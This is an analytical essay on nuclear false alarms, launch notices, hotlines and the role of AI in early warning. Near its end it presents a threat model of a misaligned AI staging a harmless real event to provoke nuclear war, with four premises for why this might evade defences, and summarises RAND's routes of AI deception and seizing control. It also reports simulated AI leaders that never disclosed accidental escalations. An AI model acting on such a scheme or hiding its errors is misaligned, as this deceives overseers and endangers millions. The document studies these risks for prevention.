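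The controllers tried to identify the plane by its engines, but the weather was poor. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported flashing lights, which would be odd for a spy plane, but this raised no doubts on the ground. He shot the plane down on orders, killing all 269 people on board. Borning notes that the airliner had entered Soviet airspace more than two hours earlier and was about to leave it. The controllers had far more time than Petrov would have, but they would lose their chance to act once the plane left.

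Iranian forces made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qasem Soleimani, and its air defences were expecting a counterattack. Minutes after Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, a Revolutionary Guard crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it properly, so the airliner seemed to be approaching the city when it was climbing away. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without permission.

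These disasters cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the stray aircraft that air defences left alone. But they do show that trained people under pressure can fail to recognise a harmless event. Soviet officers had just killed 269 civilians amid the same tension that made Petrov's superiors fear an attack in 1983.

Officers in the nuclear cases differed from air-defence crews mainly in what they could do and what they were looking for. An air-defence crew expects single aircraft, so a lone intruder seems plausible to them, whereas an attack of only five missiles seemed implausible to Petrov. The authority to fire is also held at a much lower level in air defence, sometimes in practice by one man at a launcher. If the crew wait, the target may escape or hit something, while a nuclear state that waits to see whether one missile is real keeps most of its forces.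 Restraint in the nuclear cases therefore owed more to arrangements that made waiting possible than to better judgement.

Those arrangements did not cover every nuclear weapon. If the nuclear-armed F-102s over Alaska in October 1962 had met the Soviet MiGs, the encounter would have resembled the airliner cases more than the alarm at Thule.

In both airliner disasters, the information that would have saved the aircraft already existed. Flight 007 was a scheduled service, and Tehran's air traffic controllers had cleared Flight 752 for take-off. The people who decided to fire either lacked this information or did not connect it with the object on their screens.

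## Telling other states about launches in advance

Governments have tried to ensure that people watching for missiles, unlike the crews who shot down the two airliners, know about harmless traffic before it appears on their screens. A launch notice tells other states in advance when and where a rocket or missile will launch. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) trace these notices back to the early 1970s and find that modest agreements between two states have lasted, while broader and more intrusive ones have mostly failed.

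### From the launch site to the warning officer

The United States and Russia have the most reliable channel. Each runs a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its capital, whose staff includes translators and technical experts. Before a missile test, one centre notifies the other. According to the State Department's notes to the agreement that created the centres, *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), they first used fax machines and planned to switch to scanned files in late 1995. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that staff test the line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end.

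The receiving government then has to get the notice to the officers who watch its radars and satellites, which no treaty partner can do for it. The Norwegian letter of December 1994 seems not to have reached those officers.

The American-Soviet agreement *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) requires each country to tell the other the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land at least 24 hours before a launch. For a launch from land, the notice must name the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The sender must give exact coordinates for the landing area but can decide how large to make it. The notice does not have to include the hour of launch or the type of missile.

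The coordinates are probably the most useful part for an officer, who can compare them with the missile's predicted landing point once its engines have stopped.

A notice also reduces the likelihood ratio of a detection, because it makes a harmless rocket much more probable. Suppose the chance that a large, harmless rocket will rise from a certain stretch of coast is 1 in 1,000 on an ordinary day. If a government has announced one launch within a four-day window, the chance on each of those days is about 1 in 4, and the ratio falls by a factor of 250. With a 27-day window, like Norway's in 1995, the chance is about 1 in 27 and the ratio falls by a factor of only 37. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but whatever the true figure, the shorter window reduces the ratio by nearly seven times as much. The calculation assumes that an attacker would not deliberately pick the same place and days.

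Under the 1988 agreement, a launch notice is valid for four days. The sender doesn't have to report a delay within that period, or a cancellation, so an officer in the receiving state may still expect a launch that has been cancelled.

Aviation and shipping authorities separately warn pilots and sailors to keep out of an area for a certain time, usually without giving the reason. China regularly issues these warnings for its missile tests and space launches, and Alberque and colleagues call this a form of launch notice "in all-but-name". But such a warning helps a radar crew only if someone recognises that the closed area is where a rocket will fall.

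### What the agreements cover

| Arrangement | Minimum notice | Covers | Leaves out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-Soviet agreement, 1988 | 24 hours | Intercontinental missiles and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Shorter-range missiles, purpose-built space launchers, research rockets | In force |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | 24 hours, under a companion agreement | Missiles, space launches and other events that could disrupt warning systems | In its first phase, all but the longest-range missiles | Never opened |
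| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | None fixed | Ballistic missiles and space launchers | Cruise missiles, and states that have not joined | 145 states take part |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | 72 hours | Ballistic missiles fired from land or from the sea's surface at targets on the surface | Cruise missiles, and missiles from submerged submarines | In force, with complaints from both sides |

The 1988 agreement replaced a much narrower rule from 1971, which required the two countries to announce only missiles that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other side. A 1979 treaty would have widened the rule somewhat, but President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1988 negotiators took launch notices out of the unfinished talks on reducing nuclear weapons and signed a separate agreement of six short articles, a separation that became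 important in 2026.

The joint centre was far more ambitious, and the Norwegian rocket was one of the reasons for it. In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share what their warning systems detected. Under a memorandum of June 2000, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have worked together in Moscow around the clock, with another 62 Russians in support. They would have exchanged data on American and Russian missile launches and, later, on more launches by other countries. A second memorandum that December added notices before and after each launch, including all space launches. It also covered any experiments in near-Earth space that might disrupt a warning system, and a research rocket climbing to 1,500 km could well have counted as such an experiment.

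The centre would have been especially useful for third-party launches. If Norway launched a rocket, the Russian and American staff could compare what they had detected, and neither side would have an obvious reason to lie. The centre would have helped less with a suspected American attack, because Russian officers could hardly have relied on an American colleague's word that there wasn't one.

The plan stalled in 2001, and the obstacles to it had little to do with the risk of misreading a rocket. The new Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the two governments could not agree on funding, taxes or liability for damage. Russia also refused to start exchanging notices while the United States pursued missile defences with its European allies. Talks resumed under President Obama, but the governments gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

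The Hague Code is open to every country and covers space launches, so it comes closest to addressing the problem of 1995. A notice under the Code should give the general class of rocket, the launch window and area, and the planned direction, but it need not say where anything will land. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out that the Code also has no firm definition of the rockets it covers. A large research rocket flies like a ballistic missile but isn't a weapon and doesn't put anything into orbit, so a government could argue for or against announcing it.

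Members keep their notices confidential, which makes compliance hard to judge from outside. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010, hoping Russia would resume. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel have never joined.

India and Pakistan agreed to limit where they test ballistic missiles, as well as to give notice of tests. Launch sites must be at least 40 km from their border and from the line that divides Kashmir, and the missiles must come down at least 75 km from either. These distances reduce the risk of a false alarm even if a notice doesn't arrive, because the flight path looks less threatening. However, the agreement allows several launches within one five-day window, and Alberque and colleagues worry that one side could fear an attack disguised as a series of tests.

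Norway revised its procedures after the 1995 alarm, and both Norway and Russia now belong to the Hague Code. Norway can now send launch notices through the Code's dedicated platform instead of by letter to embassies. The notices include the class of rocket, which would have made the Black Brant stand out. But Norway cannot guarantee that a Russian ministry will forward the notices it receives.

### American and Russian notices after New START

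New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The 1988 agreement on launch notices did not end with it. That agreement has no expiry date, and either side must give twelve months' written warning before leaving. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that the agreement remained in force independently of New START.

Russia stopped implementing New START in February 2023 but said in October that it was still announcing its missile launches. In November 2024 it notified the United States before firing the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Although this was a real attack on a third country, the notice shows how much Russia wanted to keep the United States from misreading the launch, even while the two governments were at odds over the war.

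Writing in May 2026, Alberque and colleagues had to infer that the notices were continuing, since neither side had accused the other of stopping. Better evidence came on 22 August, when the Russian foreign ministry stated that Russia gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). RT is a Russian state outlet, but the EU consortium also describes both countries as fulfilling the agreement.

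The ministry was responding to a dispute over the notice China gave of a missile test. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). Taiwanese accounts say it came down about 300 km east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before the test and contained too little information.

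On 11 August the United States and forty other countries, including Norway, called on every state that launches long-range missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. In their statement, published by Norway's mission in Geneva, they argued that notices do not restrict anyone's military development. China's ambassador called the statement "political" and said his country's voluntary notices did not oblige it to send more. Russia's foreign ministry called the demands muddled and legally baseless, but said they were not aimed at Russia, which already had such an arrangement.

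China has had a launch-notice agreement with Russia since 2009, and it told several countries about an intercontinental missile test in September 2024. It has avoided negotiating an agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues suggest that Chinese officials may fear American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch. They also found that China sees military contacts partly as a reward it can withdraw. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary system, because notices would be most likely to stop when relations were bad and officers most needed them.

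There has been little wider progress. Kimball (2026) wrote in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that the United States had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

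### Hotlines

Hotlines let governments ask each other the questions that remain once an alarm has begun. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and have updated its technology several times. Alberque and colleagues list seventeen hotlines set up between 1963 and 2024, including one between the Indian and Pakistani armies and several between China and its neighbours.

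Hotlines work much better for slow events than for fast ones. A call could have helped with Maultsby's U-2, which spent an hour and a half over Siberia, if anyone had told Kennedy in time. In 1995 Norway explained its rocket within an hour, but the rocket had come down after little more than twenty minutes. A notice sent the day before a launch can help even when the flight is short.

A warning by telephone also works only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but its rules specify 48 hours' notice of a call except in an emergency. Many American attempts to use it have failed, partly because Chinese officers need political approval before they talk to Americans. In August 2022 China broke off nearly all military contact for over a year because of tension over Taiwan.

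American and Russian officers set up a communication line to prevent clashes soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and have kept it open. On the day New START expired, the American command in Europe announced that senior commanders would resume the contacts the two sides had suspended in 2021.

### More rockets, more practice

On 5 September 2026 the German company Isar Aerospace put a rocket into orbit from Andøya, the island where the 1995 rocket took off. ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026) describes the rocket, called Spectrum, as 28 metres tall, with ten engines and a design payload of up to 1,000 kg. A test flight the year before lasted 30 seconds.

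Spectrum is a closer match for an intercontinental missile than the Black Brant was. To stay in orbit at height h, a satellite needs a speed of

v = √(gR²/(R + h)),

where R is the Earth's radius and g the strength of gravity at the ground. At 500 km this is about 7.6 km/s. A missile flying 10,000 km needs about 7.2 km/s, whereas the research rocket of 1995 reached a little over 5. A satellite launcher therefore passes through the speed of a long-range missile shortly before it reaches orbit. Its direction is more reassuring, because Andøya mainly serves satellites in orbits that cross the polar regions, and the way north from the island lies over open sea.

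Andøya launches research rockets at about the same rate as before the alarm. Norway had launched 607 by then and has now launched more than 1,200, an average of just under twenty a year in both periods. But orbital launch attempts worldwide rose from about 80 in 1995 to about 260 in 2024 and more than 300 in 2025. Missile tests have increased too, and in 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than all other countries combined.

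Alberque and colleagues see the growing number of launches as a growing danger because any launch could look like part of an attack. All else being equal, four times as many launches would mean four times as many chances for a mistake.

But crews also learn from repeated launches. An officer who sees the same kind of rocket leave the same site every week has a likely explanation even when the notice is late. About half of the orbital launches in 2025 used the American Falcon 9, so much of the growth in launches comes from a familiar rocket. The American conference counts are consistent with this, since hardly any routine detections led to anything further.

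Experience with one kind of rocket can mislead observers when another kind appears, as it did in 1995 if Podvig's early suggestion was right. The total number of launches is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A better guide would be the number of launches that involve something new, such as a new rocket, a new launch site or an unfamiliar direction. Spectrum's first flights counted as new, but the rocket will probably be familiar by its twentieth.

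As launches become more frequent, more notice windows are open at once. If every orbital launch has a four-day window, 300 launches a year means about three windows are open worldwide at any moment, compared with about one in 1995. An officer can manage three. With 27-day windows, 22 would be open at once, and there would nearly always be an announced launch pending. Commercial launches often slip because of weather or technical trouble, which tempts companies to ask for long windows. Short windows with prompt updates would serve warning crews better.

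### What a notice cannot do

Launch notices only cover planned events, not natural events or lost aircraft. Of the six events compared earlier, only the Norwegian rocket was a launch that anyone could have announced. Better notices would have prevented only that alarm, though it is one of the best known.

States also cannot give advance notice of accidental launches. On 9 March 2022 India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake, and it crashed after flying more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, but India could still have called Pakistan while the missile was in the air or just after it crashed. It did not use its hotlines, and admitted the launch two days later at a press conference.

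The recipient must also believe the message. An officer has little reason to doubt a test announcement in a calm period, but it is less convincing in a crisis, because a government planning an attack would also have reason to send a reassuring message. A third party's notice may be more credible if both rivals regard the sender as neutral. Norway, however, belongs to NATO, and a Russian officer who feared an American attack might not have treated its notice as independent. Explanations given after a launch can also be disbelieved. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the BrahMos launch was a deliberate test or provocation.

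## Whether AI in warning and intelligence work makes misreadings more or less likely

A launch notice prevents a false alarm only if someone connects it with the object on the screen within minutes. Computers are good at that kind of matching, which is one reason to use AI in early warning systems. But AI could also misclassify a harmless event as an attack, and a hurried officer might believe it.

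### What AI already does

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear weapons met in Washington to discuss the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists eight uses for AI in nuclear forces, from maintenance and planning to early warning and advice for the president. The participants said AI was already part of some nuclear command systems.

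Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the clearest example in a background paper for the meeting. The US agency that analyses satellite pictures uses machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, for much of its first sorting of images. Much American targeting, nuclear and conventional, relies on those images. Long also writes that computers already do much of the processing of infrared and radar warning data, but he describes AI there as something that could be added.

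AI is much more visible in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. With Maven, a unit of 20 people matched the performance of a targeting staff that had numbered more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. American commanders reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

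Less is known about other countries. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command and control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Both may be right, because command and control includes communications and monitoring as well as decisions. Secret nuclear work is also unlikely to appear in published requests.

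No good public evidence shows that any state uses machine learning to judge whether a launch is an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026), part of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, calls the evidence on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems "nascent" at best. The arguments on both sides are therefore mostly predictions.

### Finding the harmless explanation

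*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

The historical alarms give some idea of how much this might help, because in most of them somebody already had the information that explained the signal.

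| Alarm | What would have explained it | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | The Moon's position | Anyone with an almanac |
| Titan II test, 1962 | The launch schedule | The test centre in Florida |
| Solar storm, 1967 | Reports of a solar flare | Forecasters inside NORAD's headquarters |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | The angle between the Sun, the clouds and the satellite | Probably nobody that night |
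| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Norway's letter | The Russian foreign ministry |

Ordinary software could compare a radar track with a launch schedule or the position of the Moon. AI would be more useful for documents that weren't written for radar crews, such as the Norwegian letter or a warning to ships to avoid part of the ocean. A language model could have read the letter, plotted the landing areas and pointed out that one of the three rockets would fly 1,800 km north, but only if someone had given it the letter.

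The model of accidental war discussed earlier gives a rough idea of what extra speed is worth. In it, halving the average time that staff take to resolve an alarm squares the chance that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out. For a submarine-launched missile aimed at the United States, the chance would fall from 40 per cent to

0.4² = 16%.

For a submarine missile aimed at Russia, where the most likely decision time was effectively zero, faster analysis would hardly help.

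Software also cannot bring a missile into radar range any sooner, so radar could not confirm a satellite warning any earlier. Leaders would benefit only if planners left them the minutes that the software saved. One panellist at the Washington meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because slow human channels such as diplomacy leave room for restraint.

### Six hundred small rockets and one large one

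The main technical objection, which Horowitz points out, is that engineers would have to train a system on simulated attacks, since there are no records of real ones. Long is more optimistic because there are plenty of records of earlier missile launches. Those records would help with recognising a missile, which a system could learn to do very well because warning satellites detect launches every day. Judging whether the missile was part of an attack is a different task, and the system would have no real attacks to learn from.

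An AI system trained on the roughly 600 small rockets that Norway launched from Andøya before 1995, along with records of ballistic missiles, might have misclassified the much larger Black Brant as a missile.

How an AI classifier would have labelled the rocket depends on which features it had learned to rely on. If it relied mainly on the launch site, it would have correctly labelled the rocket harmless, but it might also have dismissed a real missile from a submarine off the same coast. If it relied mainly on speed and height, it would probably have labelled the rocket a ballistic missile. Many classifiers have to choose one of the categories they were trained on, and they can report high confidence in the nearest one even when the object resembles none of them.

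The formula used earlier to estimate the chance of a launch, 1/(n + 2) after n harmless events, shows how much depends on this choice. If the Black Brant counts as one more rocket from Andøya, the estimated chance that it is hostile is

1/(600 + 2) ≈ 0.2%.

If it counts as the first of a new kind, n is zero and the estimate is 50 per cent. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the danger, though both can be calculated from the same records.

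A better system would accurately report that it had no comparable launch on record, but the officer would still face an unidentified missile, much as the Russian operators did. The letter would have helped more, and so would a calculation of where the rocket would land. That calculation relies on the laws of motion and works equally well for a rocket of a new size.

A general-purpose language model would have some advantage over a narrow classifier, because its training text includes descriptions of large research rockets. It could suggest the right explanation without having seen this particular rocket. It could also produce a convincing but harmless explanation for a real attack.

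Testing would not fully resolve the problem, because it cannot establish how much more likely an alarm is during an attack than when there is none. Years of peacetime operation can show how often the system raises false alarms in peacetime, but not how it would perform in a real attack. They also provide little evidence about false alarms in a crisis, when both sides move their forces in unusual ways. Messmer regards this difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

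### Several reports from one mistake

AI could also make one mistake look like several independent reports. If a radar crew, a satellite analyst and an intelligence officer all use the same model, the same error may mislead all three. Their agreement would add little evidence, like the reports at Suez that came from a single rumour.

Combining more kinds of data in one assessment can create the same problem. Long suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about an enemy's readiness and submarine patrols to the sensor data. This makes sense if no one uses any other assessment, but NORAD's old rule counted strategic intelligence as a source separate from the sensors. If software has already raised its estimate of the likelihood of an attack because enemy submarines have left port, an officer who then adds that intelligence counts it twice. To prevent this, the software would need to report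 what the sensors detected separately from what analysts already suspected.

The Washington participants thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites might increase the risk of an accident, whereas Long considered the added risk of a false alarm "likely modest" compared with the present system. Neither side offered measurements. The report recommends testing for false alarms and testing the people and the software together, and the results would be a better basis for a judgement than either opinion.

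AI could also help reveal when separate reports share a source. Software that tracked where each claim came from could have shown an analyst in 1956 that the alarm over the lost Canberra rested partly on the rumour about the MiGs. Whether AI helps or harms depends largely on whether it keeps the original reports or replaces them with a polished summary.

### Whether officers defer to the machine

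Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can make people follow bad advice or miss a problem because the machine has not raised an alarm. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

Kahn and colleagues tested future US Army officers for this bias. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets judged whether aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets learned whether its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with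 some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, a statistical model that allows for differences between the groups gives rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians.

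Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would suggest that distrust was the bigger problem. That figure is doubtful. The design gave AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received it about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 times.

The analysis covers nearly all the trials (516), so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes a narrower selection. If it does, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

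The result on wrong advice is more reliable, but it is hard to apply to a warning centre. The cadets could see the aircraft, while a warning officer sees only what the system displays. The experiment also did not test whether people miss an event when the machine gives no alert. The machine's advice was wrong half the time, whereas a working warning system is right almost every day. Earlier research found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate machines.

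The cadets also switched almost twice as often when they believed the source had been tested extensively, 8.5 per cent of the time compared with 4.6 per cent. That is sensible if the testing was good. But if a supplier or commander exaggerates a system's test results, well-trained officers may be misled too.

Distrust can be just as dangerous. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the computer's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. An officer might likewise ignore a system that correctly identified a research rocket.

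Horowitz expects people to trust AI too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. That is plausible for software whose users soon find out when it is wrong. Warning officers get this feedback from false alarms but not from real attacks, so they may never learn how far to trust a system that reports an attack.

### Accidents in simulated crises

Language models have also had to interpret each other's accidents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Whenever a player chose a nuclear action, including a threat, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. Only the player whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

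Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever did. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. Payne attributes this to a well-known human error, explaining other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

The silence is more worrying than the misreading, because the other side can't use an innocent explanation it never receives. The misreading is less clearly an error. In one of Payne's examples, a model wrote that its opponent had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at a 15 per cent chance per turn, accidents alone would produce such a run in only about one of every 450 five-turn stretches. The model was probably right that most of those moves were deliberate.

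Every accident also made an action more aggressive, as *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical online post, points out. Two of the three games that reached all-out nuclear war did so because of an accident, and those games ended at once, so neither side had a chance to explain. The models were playing national leaders, not warning officers, and the results do not show how a model would assess a radar track.

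### People using AI as the likelier danger

In the AI Frontiers article, Peter Singer, a writer on war and technology (not the philosopher), argues that political leaders will never hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that the real danger is how people will use AI. He says an AI arms race makes governments feel less secure, and that AI adds to misperception through deception, software errors and leaders' poor grasp of what the technology can do. He also says AI helps guide weapons that leave people less time to decide.

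Singer writes that boost-glide weapons, which a rocket lifts before they glide and manoeuvre towards their targets, could cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. That may overstate the loss for a country with good warning satellites, which would still detect the hot rocket at launch. But radars would detect a low-flying glider much later than a ballistic missile, so leaders might have to decide with a report from only one kind of sensor.

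Singer is probably right that no president wants to give up the decision, but software can influence it without having authority to make it. In the American procedure, the warning teams' level of confidence determines whether staff alert the president at all. If AI mistakenly raised that level, a person would still make every decision, but based on a false report. This danger fits Singer's argument about misperception, though he says little about warning systems.

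### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not use AI for key nuclear decisions, according to Horowitz. His list does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and the American defence act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

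Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding about military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

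Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have disavowed launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Kimball adds that there are no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone to account. American and Chinese experts proposed more specific measures in September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, these include red lines around nuclear systems and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

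Most of these promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. In all the historical false alarms, people made the decisions, and the danger came from a misleading report. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as carrying them out. But that human may only pass on a machine's conclusion. Horowitz suggests that countries could also agree on human involvement in early warning. To be useful, such an agreement would have to guarantee that officers can see the sensor data behind an assessment and have time to question it.

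## Could an AI arrange such an event on purpose?

Nobody intended the harmless events in the historical record to look like an attack. The Norwegian scientists were studying the upper atmosphere, and Captain Maultsby was trying to fly home. But since the 1950s strategists have worried that someone might deliberately provoke a nuclear war between two other states, and some now ask whether an AI could do so. In theory, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) could arrange a real but harmless event so that a nuclear power might mistake it for an attack. The historical cases suggest that this would be a very unreliable way to start a war, although they can't rule out that it would work. Forged evidence looks like a more serious danger than a staged harmless event.

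### Catalytic war before AI

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party sets off deliberately. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed by it. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, included it among the ways a nuclear war might begin in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The book sold 30,000 copies, according to the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded, so the idea reached the public as well as specialists.

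*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) describes a war in which a third party attacks a nuclear power, the victim blames its main rival, and the two retaliate against each other. The third party was usually assumed to be a small or new nuclear state. It might hope to survive with little damage while the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed each other, and then to influence the terms of peace.

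Many people thought the plan unworkable. If either superpower found out who was responsible, it would almost certainly destroy the small state's leadership, and no likely gain was worth that risk. Better warning systems and better communication between Washington and Moscow also made the mistake less likely. No catalytic nuclear war happened, but that is weak evidence that one was impossible, since few states had both the means and a reason to try.

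Kobe's third party makes a real attack, so the victim's leaders know that someone has hit them and have to work out who. With a harmless event, they would first have to mistake it for an attack. A harmless event is therefore much less likely to work than a catalytic attack, though it is easier to arrange. A state that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates might respond to Kobe's attack, but not to a stray aircraft or a research rocket.

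### AI as a tool and AI as the third party

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revived the idea and widened it. His definition covers any process by which a third party deliberately draws nuclear rivals into a war or makes one worse, including simulating an attack, for example with a false alert. His third parties are people, such as terrorists, criminals and groups working for a state, who use AI as one of their tools. He argues that deceiving a nuclear power is becoming more realistic for such a group than acquiring a bomb. The old objection about punishment is also somewhat weaker, because a group with an apocalyptic world view may not care what happens afterwards.

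Johnson illustrates this with four fictional scenarios. They involve a cyber operation that each of two rivals blames on the other, interference with early warning, a swarm of drones sent against surveillance systems, and a deepfake (a realistic recording of something that never happened). In his shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a group deceives two states at once, and one attacks because it believes it is about to be attacked.

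Johnson's scenarios are weak at the last step, because he writes in a decision to attack, which never followed in the historical cases. He does describe other possible endings, in which software exposes the fake or one government reassures the other through a private channel. His main evidence for the bad ending is psychological. People judge quickly under pressure and tend to see what they expect. That is true, but some of the people in the historical cases also had doubts under pressure, and we cannot tell from the psychology alone how often such doubts prevent an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of Johnson's later book *AI and the Bomb*, is more favorable and calls the book the most important on preventing nuclear war in recent years.

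RAND, an American research institute, considered an AI acting for itself in a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report. RAND examined three routes to nuclear use: a government might put AI into its chain of decisions, an AI might deceive decision-makers, or an AI might take control without permission. The deception could be "soft", such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data or signals. RAND found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by any of these routes.

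The finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the study tested whether an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, writes that some people would probably survive even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. This finding concerns the effects of a nuclear war and leaves open whether an AI could start one.

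In November 2025 RAND summarised its study *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add further protection. The historical false alarms fit this view, though there are too few to prove it.

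Neither Johnson's scenarios nor RAND's three routes include a real but harmless event. Johnson's broad definition would cover one, but everything in his scenarios is hostile or forged. RAND's nearest category, "hard" deception, assumes that someone has manipulated the data. The case for worrying about a real event therefore has to be pieced together from these works and the history.

### Four premises

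The argument can be set out like this:

1. A real event needs no forged sensor data, so protecting military computers from intruders does not prevent it.
2. Because something is really there, more than one kind of sensor will confirm it.
3. The people who carry it out may be innocent, with no idea that anything is wrong, so they have no reason to refuse.
4. During a crisis, officers and leaders will be readier to believe that the event is part of an attack.

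If all four are true, a misaligned AI could raise the chance of a nuclear war without breaking into any military system.

A real event can set off a false alarm without any forged data, as a falling rocket body did when it triggered the alarm that woke Colonel Odom. But no scientific institute or private company could launch enough real rockets to match the simulated attack of November 1979, which filled NORAD's screens with missiles. A harmless event is therefore likely to look like a small attack, and the small size of the apparent attacks in 1962, 1983 and 1995 was a reason to doubt them.

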